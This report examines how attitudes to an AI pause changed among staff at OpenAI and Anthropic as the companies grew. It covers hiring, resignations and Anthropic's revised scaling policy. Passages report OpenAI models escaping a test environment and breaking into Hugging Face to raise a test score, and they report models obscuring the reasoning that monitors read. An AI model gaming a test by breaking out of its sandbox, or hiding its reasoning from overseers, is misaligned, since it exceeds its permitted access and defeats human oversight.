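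Growing alarm about AI could lower support for a pause inside the labs. If a frightening incident persuades worried engineers that nobody should be building these systems, some of them will stop applying to the labs. Support for a halt would then rise in surveys of the profession while falling among the labs' new recruits.

### What an interview can detect

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for commitment to their missions when they hire. OpenAI's public interview guide lists alignment with the company's mission among the qualities interviewers want. In early 2025 Anthropic asked applicants not to use AI to write their applications, because it wanted to understand their personal interest in the company. That summer it relaxed the rule to let them polish their materials with Claude.

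In his interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei said he would rather have a hundred very capable people who all shared the mission than a thousand of whom only two hundred did. He was putting the proportion of staff who shared the mission ahead of their number.

Interviewers can test whether a candidate understands the mission, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the candidate would give anything up for it. Anyone can read Anthropic's published essays on AI risk and prepare a thoughtful answer about why safety matters. The candidate may even be sincere, since people who want a job often persuade themselves of its importance in the weeks before the interview.

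Interviewers in Zambia also struggled to identify prosocial applicants. Ashraf and colleagues compared the hiring panels' choices with random picks from the same applicants. In districts with community posters, the panels' choices had clearly better exam scores than the random picks (25.6 against 23.1) but almost identical prosociality (2.55 against 2.54). In districts with career posters, the panels did better than chance on prosociality, possibly because they were choosing talented people who were also prosocial. The panels consisted of experienced local officials and neighbourhood committee members, some of whom probably knew the candidates, unlike most interviewers at an AI lab.

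Recruits also tend to repeat what employers have told them. The researchers gave the new Zambian health workers 50 beans to divide among cards describing the benefits of the job. Those who had seen the career poster put 38% more beans on career opportunities than the other group did. After a year of identical training, the two groups gave much the same answers. The exercise measured how people saw the job, not what they valued, but an interviewer who asks "why do you want to work here?" gets a similar mixture of the candidate's motives and the company's advertising.

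A candidate's past behaviour seems to be better evidence. In Uganda, women who had volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit, and those who donated more to the health charity were also more likely to stay. For a lab, the equivalent might be having worked on AI safety when it paid badly, or having turned down a lucrative job over it. That evidence is getting scarcer, because young researchers who have only known well-paid safety jobs have never had to give up money for safety.

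Even if a company could test perfectly for belief in its mission, it might not hire the people who would back a pause. Interviewers at a company that thinks the world is better off with it at the frontier may see a candidate's enthusiasm for pausing unilaterally as a misunderstanding of the strategy. The candidate they hire may care just as much about safety but be more comfortable building the next model.

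### Who leaves and where they go

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that keeps a database of people's careers. It reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If recruits left at a constant rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of those remaining each year, and OpenAI about 18%. These figures predate Anthropic's stock market listing, which may have changed people's reasons for staying.

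SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were about eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was close to eleven to one. The figures don't include people's reasons for moving. Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but Anthropic was also growing faster than its rivals, and fast-growing companies tend to hire from all their competitors.

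Moves like these can leave both companies with a smaller share of staff who support a pause, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30% of OpenAI's staff and 50% of Anthropic's would back some pause, as would 40% of the engineers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic. The share falls at OpenAI because the movers were more supportive than the colleagues they left, and at Anthropic because they are less supportive than the colleagues they join. The total number of supporters in the industry stays the same.

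If worried employees are more likely to leave, the staff who remain are less worried on average. Of the 300 recruits in the example, 110 would back a pause. If 40 of those supporters and 30 of the others leave, 70 supporters remain among 230 people, and support drops from 37% to 30%. In Schneider's cycle, too, people who don't fit in leave. At a lab that is becoming more commercial, they may increasingly be the people who joined out of fear.

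It would take a great many resignations to change the share of a large company's staff who support a pause, but a single team can change quickly. In a hypothetical lab of 5,000 people, 1,000 would back a pause, including 160 of the 200 people on the safety team. If 100 of those 160 resign, support falls from 20% to 18.4% across the company and from 80% to 60% within the team. If the company then fills the vacancies with recruits whose views match the company average, support within the team drops to about 40%. Executives who ask the safety team whether to delay a model would then be consulting a group with very different views.

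Some worried staff stay and speak up about their concerns. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build more powerful AI, key staff members still at the company publicly endorsed his view, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. People who left AI labs earlier had given similar warnings without that kind of backing. The endorsements of Coxon's view don't show what proportion of Anthropic's staff agreed with him.

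### Should worried staff leave?

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, asked safety-minded employees to leave. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must get ahead of China, and each company's belief that it alone can be trusted to go first. He also doubts that governments will regulate the companies in time.

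Bengio says he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He thinks people inside the labs risk doing the same. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was focus on making their own work as safe as possible.

He has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so he could plausibly offer some readers jobs.

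Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is one of the best arguments for staying. A researcher at Anthropic can study its strongest models before release and warn executives while there is still time to change the models. Someone who has left may not learn about a problem until the public does.

Another argument for staying is that the replacement may be just as able and less worried. The lab would then carry on at the same speed with less dissent, and the worried researcher would have given up a vote, a say in hiring and the ability to refuse an assignment. If every worried employee took Bengio's advice, a board that wanted a pause would have almost no staff willing to stay through one.

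The few people who know how to run the largest training jobs are harder to replace, so losing them slows the lab directly. A group that leaves together could also slow the lab, even if each member is replaceable, because the lab can't hire and train so many people at once. Bengio addressed his appeal to a whole profession, and it would work much better if people acted on it together, since a company has plenty of time to adjust to one resignation a month.

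His strongest answer to the case for staying is that people change when they stay. The argument about votes and refusals assumes that worried employees remain willing to use them. If Coxon is right about the fatalism of his colleagues, some of them have already stopped trying to slow the company down, though a survey would still count them as pause supporters. Their resignations would do little harm to the chances of a pause. But employees who still argue with managers and would refuse dangerous work give up real influence by resigning, and they are probably the most likely to be moved by Bengio's appeal.

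Some people who leave try to keep part of the access they had. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, whatever its intentions. An outside evaluator can publish criticism that an employee might have to keep internal, and doesn't own stock that would lose value in a pause. But it depends on the companies for access, and has no say in whom they hire to replace the people who left.

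## How did attitudes to safety change at OpenAI as it grew?

Most of what outsiders know about attitudes to safety inside OpenAI comes from people who were leaving. They knew the company first-hand, but people who resign with a public letter usually have a grievance. Press reports depend on who was willing to talk, and OpenAI writes its own statements partly for customers, regulators and future investors. All this evidence covers a few dozen people at a company with thousands of employees.

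### The safety teams of 2024

In mid-2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. According to an April 2026 summary in Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Both leaders of the team resigned in the same week of May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not criticise the company in public, but Jan Leike did in posts on X, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership over priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat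 to shiny products." Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Leike's testimony and The New Yorker's figure agree, but they may not be independent, since former members of a team are the people most likely to tell a reporter how much computing power it received.

OpenAI then split up the team and merged it into others, according to *Openness on OpenAI* by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was on the team while on leave from his university. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities but left for Anthropic that August. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

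Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI earlier in 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had once worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and AGI safety is the effort to keep it from causing a catastrophe. The figures are one critic's estimate, and he must have learned of several of the departures secondhand because they came after his own.

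If Kokotajlo was right, both growth and departures shrank this group's share of the staff. If all 30 were at OpenAI in late 2023, when it had 770 employees, they made up 3.9% of the staff. By August 2024 the company had perhaps 1,300 employees, so their share would have fallen to 2.3% even if none of them had left. With 16 left, it was 1.2%.

In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving, partly because OpenAI restricted what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. A mission alignment team, set up in 2024 to help ensure that AGI benefits humanity, lasted until early 2026, according to the blog Future Humanism.

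OpenAI doesn't seem to have built another team with Superalignment's remit and promised budget. The safety work that continued was closer to the products. A safety systems group carried on, and staff applied the Preparedness Framework, written mostly in 2023, which sets out how dangerous a model's abilities can become before the company must hold it back or add safeguards. Others wrote the safety reports that accompany major launches.

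There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across other teams. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can change the model, while a separate team may write papers that nobody uses. But a separate team has a manager who can complain about its budget, and its members can refuse work or resign together. Worried staff scattered across a dozen teams would find it much harder to press executives for a pause.

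### What the people who left objected to

Several other safety researchers explained their departures in public. William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI and was on the Superalignment team, said he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). Rosie Campbell of AGI Readiness told colleagues that changes over the previous year had unsettled her. Futurism reports that after her team was closed, she thought she could do more for safe AGI from outside. Steven Adler said publicly in January 2025 that the race pushed every lab to speed up (Fortune, 2025).

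Some objections had little to do with catastrophe. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over ads in ChatGPT. She thought users had trusted the chatbot with unusually private information, and she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's, according to Tech Brew (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware, left soon afterwards over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but said she had deep respect for Altman and the team. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* describes her departure as not acrimonious.

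Not all of these people should be counted as supporters of a pause. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which trains models as powerful as OpenAI's, so they evidently didn't think the work should stop. OpenAI could have met Leike's main complaint with more computers. An employee could share Hitzig's view of advertising and still want the next model trained on schedule. Adler comes closest to supporting a pause because he objected to the speed itself, but he blamed a race, so he might back only a conditional pause.

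They mostly blamed executives' decisions about computing power, advertising or military work. The attitudes of newer colleagues hardly come into it.

### An engineer's view of a company that tripled

Calvin French-Owen, who co-founded the customer data company Segment, is a useful witness because he left OpenAI without a grievance. He worked there as an engineer from May 2024 to June 2025 and quit because he wanted a fresh start (dates from Shibu (2025), *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI, According to an Employee*). The company grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in that time. Willison (2025) notes that French-Owen was already in the top 30% by tenure after thirteen months, in a post on his reflections. That fits the headcounts, since the original 1,000 would have been a third of the 3,000, minus those who had left.

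French-Owen compared the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He said a group of scientists and tinkerers accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app, and the company then began aiming to sell to businesses and governments.

A former OpenAI engineer thought critics underestimated how many people at the company worked on safety. But he saw them working mostly on practical risks: hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, help with making biological weapons, self-harm, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. He saw less work on the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself or seeking power, though some people did study it. TechCrunch's *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it’s really like to work there* covers this part of his account.

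French-Owen and Kokotajlo could both be right. The number of people studying a future loss of control may have halved while the number dealing with present harms grew quickly. The kind of safety work matters for a pause, because someone who works on prompt injection is looking for a fix that lets a launch go ahead, and can keep improving it afterwards. Biological weapons are the exception on French-Owen's list, because nobody can recall a pathogen. A company could employ hundreds of conscientious people in jobs like these, few of whom had ever had to think about whether training should stop.

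His view was limited. As a product engineer who had spent seven weeks in a sprint to release Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he probably met more people who ship products than people who worry about superintelligence.

In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Calvin’s reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen also describes a "very significant" pipeline of engineers from Meta. He thought OpenAI resembled early Meta, with a blockbuster app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly. Fortune's 2024 report on the safety departures also mentions OpenAI's commercial hires, including a former Meta executive.

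Experience at a company like Meta could well affect how people think about a pause. An engineer who has spent years releasing features, watching metrics and fixing whatever broke will find it natural to handle AI models the same way. This effect shouldn't be overstated, because Kalinowski also came from Meta, where she worked on augmented reality glasses, and she resigned on principle.

### Warnings from people still in charge

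Until 2026, the best-known warnings about OpenAI came from people who had left or were leaving. Then people still running the company began to say similar things.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and the company paused some of its training. He later told a podcaster that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. A few months earlier, The New Yorker had quoted him saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff."

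Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further than Altman. He compared a coming explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear reaction and called for the labs to coordinate on slowing down. He was one of more than 1,200 lab employees who signed Pacing the Frontier that month.

The most senior warning came from Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. He published his essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), on OpenAI's website on September 6 under his own name and title, so it is both a personal account and a company statement. He writes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international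 coordination a top priority.

One of his reasons is technical. Current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and staff can read it to find out what the model was trying to do. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise that text during training, because doing so could teach the model to disguise a bad plan. Pachocki reports that reading the reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, because models now mix it with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. A researcher who runs the tests would see the results every week, but a salesperson would have no particular reason to know any of this.

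Pachocki makes a qualified commitment to unilateral pauses, saying OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed," but he does not ask the company to stop. He also says it is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI.

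On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, a contrast that Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). The people who see such figures first also have the most reason to be frightened by them, so the contrast is not necessarily hypocrisy.

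Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a personal essay that humans could lose control of AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him and describes a debate inside the company over how fast it can safely go. Ball worked on AI policy at the White House until August 2025, so he was alarmed despite joining OpenAI after most of its growth.

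OpenAI's political conduct helps test these statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Greg Brockman, its president, and his wife had promised $50 million to a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that he withdrew his support after a backlash. By then the company's official position had also changed. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), three days after Pachocki's essay. This was a promise about lobbying, which demands less of the company than delaying a model.

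### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken." He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) repeats his remark that, after three and a half years, he was one of the company's longest-serving employees.

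Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He also wanted more safety research before anyone builds more capable systems. Robinson framed this as a change of culture, but in practice he was asking for something close to a pause, and a company that did it alone would fall behind its rivals.

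OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. OpenAI had paused some work that summer, so the claim had some basis. But the reply doesn't really address Robinson's complaint that the company waits for trouble to appear before it slows down.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." French-Owen, who had a much more favorable view of OpenAI's safety work, also thought that everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing. If both are right, well-meaning people can still produce careless results when the launch schedule gives them too little time.

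### Did growth make the staff careless?

The order of events makes it hard to attribute a decline in OpenAI's concern for safety to its hiring thousands of people who cared less about it. Leike's complaints, and the shortage of computing power behind them, date from when OpenAI had around a thousand employees or fewer. Its leaders decided how much computing power the Superalignment team got, and the new sales staff had no part in that decision.

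The leaders had made the most important decision long before. Pachocki writes that OpenAI realized around 2017 that progress came mainly from computing power, and that it then sought far more of it than it had planned, believing this was the only way to influence how AGI turned out. To pay for it, OpenAI raised money from investors and hired staff to build and sell products. On this account, growth was largely a result of the strategy, so it can't be the original cause of the strategy's neglect of safety.

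OpenAI's leadership also set the policy of iterative deployment. In March 2025, Brundage accused the company of rewriting the policy's history. He thought a new company post on safety shifted the policy towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, the policy became less cautious but kept its name. Newcomers would have learned the later version as the normal way to work, perhaps without knowing that longer-serving colleagues remembered a different one.

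Events explain the alarm of 2026 better than hiring does. Hiring can change the average opinion of a workforce, but it can't explain why Altman himself was talking quite differently in July than he had to The New Yorker. The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious reason. By August he was also saying that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment."

Some of the apparent rise in alarm since 2023 is probably due to people speaking more openly. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after the first promising results on reasoning models, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. He was evidently worried three years before he published *An Alien Mind*. Former employees were also freer to talk after May 2024, when OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had restricted criticism of the company.

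Growth could still have diluted concern about safety among OpenAI's staff. Pachocki and Robinson both joined in 2023 or earlier, so their alarm is a poor guide to what newcomers think. Warnings could have grown louder even as the average employee became less willing to pause. French-Owen's account fits this possibility, since the safety work he saw in 2025 mostly aimed to make products safe enough to release.

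Hiring may also have affected which concerns could reach the leadership. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names four people who had recently left by August 2026: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had run the mission alignment team; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. They had run much of what was left after the 2024 closures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause that month. He is an outsider guessing at other people's intentions, but if executives believed this too, a fairly small number of researchers may have helped bring about the pause.

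### The employees nobody hears from

OpenAI has published no internal survey of its staff's views on risk or pausing. A company of its size very likely runs staff surveys, and it would be normal for them to include a question about whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns. The results by department and year of hiring would be better evidence of how growth affected attitudes to safety than all the resignation letters combined.

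The views of commercial staff are almost completely unknown. No well-known resignation essay has come from someone in OpenAI's sales or customer deployment teams. They might be indifferent to the risks or assume that the researchers have them under control. Some may be more worried than the researchers because they have watched customers give AI agents access to systems that weren't properly secured.

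The public record also includes few people who think OpenAI is too cautious. An engineer frustrated by delays can move to a faster competitor without publicly explaining why, so published testimony probably overstates how worried the staff are.

Worried employees also have reasons to keep quiet. According to Bot Mutiny, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between these departures and Robinson's resignation. Whatever the facts behind the departures, a researcher who wanted to publicize an alarming test result would have to consider them first.

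## How did attitudes to safety change at Anthropic as it grew?

A group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had led the teams that built OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had overseen its policy and safety teams. Roose (2023) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that the founders first considered studying the safety of other companies' models. They decided that their research required powerful models of their own, so they first had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors for chips.

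### A company of 160 people

Roose, a New York Times columnist, spent several weeks at Anthropic in 2023, when it had 160 employees. One said he often had trouble falling asleep because he worried so much about AI. Another thought there was a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

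In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had built a version of Claude but didn't release it to the public because employees feared that people would misuse it. This was the closest the company came to a costly pause in its early years, since OpenAI then took most of the chatbot market. But nobody knew in 2022 how big that market would be, so the staff weren't knowingly giving up large revenues.

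Many of Anthropic's early hires belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Its members were among the first to worry about AI wiping out humanity, and some took jobs in AI to reduce the risk. Much of the company's early money came from the movement's wealthy supporters, including Sam Bankman-Fried, who put in more than $500 million before his crypto exchange collapsed. Both Amodeis rejected the label but said they sympathised with some of the ideas.

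These people feared AI but still wanted to build it. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, told Roose that a developer who truly believed in existential risk should stop making more advanced models. Amodei replied that researchers have to build the most powerful models to study their dangers, and that some of the discoveries that make models more dangerous also help make them safer. He also argued that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would be left. Anthropic's leaders were making this argument against a unilateral pause when the company had 160 employees.

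Ben Mann was the least worried person Roose met at Anthropic, and said he was "actually not too concerned." Three years later he signed Pacing the Frontier. He seems to have become more concerned while the company grew more than thirtyfold, though he is only one person and his signature doesn't show how worried he was.

Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that many thoughtful people arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers, then became worried when they saw how fast the models were improving. If that still happens, Anthropic can hire thousands of sceptics without its staff becoming less concerned on average. However, the effect is probably strongest in people who watch the models improve up close.

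### Passing the outlook on

A small company can teach newcomers what it cares about through conversations over lunch, but Anthropic, with thousands of employees, has relied partly on written rules.

The most important of these is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which sets out how Anthropic handles catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) later said that one purpose of the policy had been to make the importance of safeguards clear to "the large and growing organization."

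Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how this worked for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, previously ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker closely tied to effective altruism, and began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025.

Researchers built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, to block jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that outside companies offering Claude used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave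 everyone a public goal, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments to keep them working towards it.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this level of protection without the policy or something very like it. If so, a large company can get employees to work carefully even if they don't share its founders' fears. But requiring engineers to install a classifier doesn't give them a reason to support a six-month pause.

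Karnofsky also worried about overly burdensome rules. He thought staff who found a safeguard unreasonable might follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and that a wide range of people might come to dislike safety work in general. A safety adviser at a company made up mostly of effective altruists would have had less reason to worry about this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets ordinary employees with regular security clearance read the unredacted version of the company's reports on catastrophic risk. A salesperson can therefore find out how dangerous the company thinks its models are, though many probably don't have time to read the reports. Staff can anonymously report violations of the policy, and the board receives quarterly updates on those complaints. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees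 from raising safety concerns.

Apart from the former employees who told Nolan about strains on the company's culture, few insiders have said whether any of this works. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025, resigned in February 2026 with a letter to colleagues. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reports that he was proud of his work and saw the peril as coming from a series of connected crises, not just AI. Landymore, writing for Futurism, found hints of internal tension in the letter but almost no specifics. The letter is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think.

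People with similar backgrounds to the early hires kept joining. One of them explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and a commenter asked why they felt comfortable taking company stock. The commenter argued that someone whose job includes judging whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money if they conclude that it isn't.

Effective altruists who plan to give their money away have a subtler version of this problem. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and employees plan large gifts too. A pause that lowered Anthropic's share price would also shrink those donations. An employee who doesn't want the money for themselves could still oppose a pause because it would leave less for malaria nets or AI safety research.

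### The promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Models in 2023 needed only level 2 protections. Level 3, which included much stricter security, applied to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic committed to pause if a model needed safeguards that the company hadn't yet built.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | Exceptions |
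|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | Whenever its models' abilities got ahead of the required safeguards | An "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Only if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards that it hadn't yet matched | No general promise to stop remained |

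The written promise had always had an exception, but staff often described it as firmer than that. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued that such policies were a workable kind of pause. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't said when it would stop, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

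Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has long criticised Anthropic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from hackers working for governments. Habryka is relying on his memory of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, agreed that in 2023 and 2024 many staff had presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be. Thomas said he was one of those who had shown poor judgement.

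Thomas also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. Some employees therefore probably joined Anthropic expecting it to stop if things became dangerous. Without that promise, people who would insist on a pause have less reason to apply, so the rewrite may lower support for a pause among future recruits.

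### What replaced it

In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its level 3 protections and promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It moved the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

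Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards, Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards matched theirs.

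The promise to delay while in the lead would cost Anthropic money, since the company could be holding back a product nobody else had, but it doesn't require the company to fall behind. The promise to match careful competitors is a kind of conditional pause. Karnofsky described these commitments as a way to signal intentions and did not expect them to solve the problem of coordinating rival companies.

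In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards that the company could relax if others were careless. Under the new policy, they write, the company begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to keeping a promise they already thought the company was unlikely to honour.

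Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, partly because he saw no plausible way to protect models from government hackers within two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years. He also thought a pause would persuade few people, because the evidence of danger would probably be unclear when the company first had to stop. Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

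Karnofsky also complained that the people assessing the models were under enormous pressure not to declare one too dangerous, because they knew that doing so could force the company to stop. He didn't think they had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself. Employees who backed the promise in principle would have faced the same temptation each time it might have applied.

Anthropic might have had to act on its promise quite soon. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown if a model crossed a certain threshold for speeding up AI research. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept the same test in its new policy. The test is whether a model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from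 future models. Someone applying the old policy strictly might have waited for a model that had already passed the test, but the dispute over whether to pause would have arisen within nine months of the policy's rewrite.

### How staff reacted to the rewrite

The employees who commented under their own names mostly defended the change. Kaplan told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors raced ahead, and denied that Anthropic had made a U-turn. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, "which is sad." Thomas thought the new policy was better but felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original.

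In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Hubinger said he had only been explaining where the policy's lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. He also said people should now put less faith in such policies, because he had always expected them to work by becoming law, and that was now extremely unlikely.

These employees disagree about how much regret is appropriate, but none has publicly called for keeping a promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky came closest to supporting a unilateral pause. He believes one could be right in certain future circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doesn't think anyone can write those circumstances into a rule in advance.

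Staff had plenty of time to object to the policy. Thomas says employees had wide access to early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, and many could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. Karnofsky says there was a fair amount of debate inside the company about whether the new goals would motivate people as strongly as the threat of having to stop training. It is harder to know whether anyone argued for the threat because they wanted training to stop.

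Mowshowitz thought that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but that Anthropic should still lose some trust over it. He had more faith in the stands the company takes in the moment, such as its refusal to give way in its dispute with the Pentagon, than in its promises about the future. He said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that seriously hurts the company.

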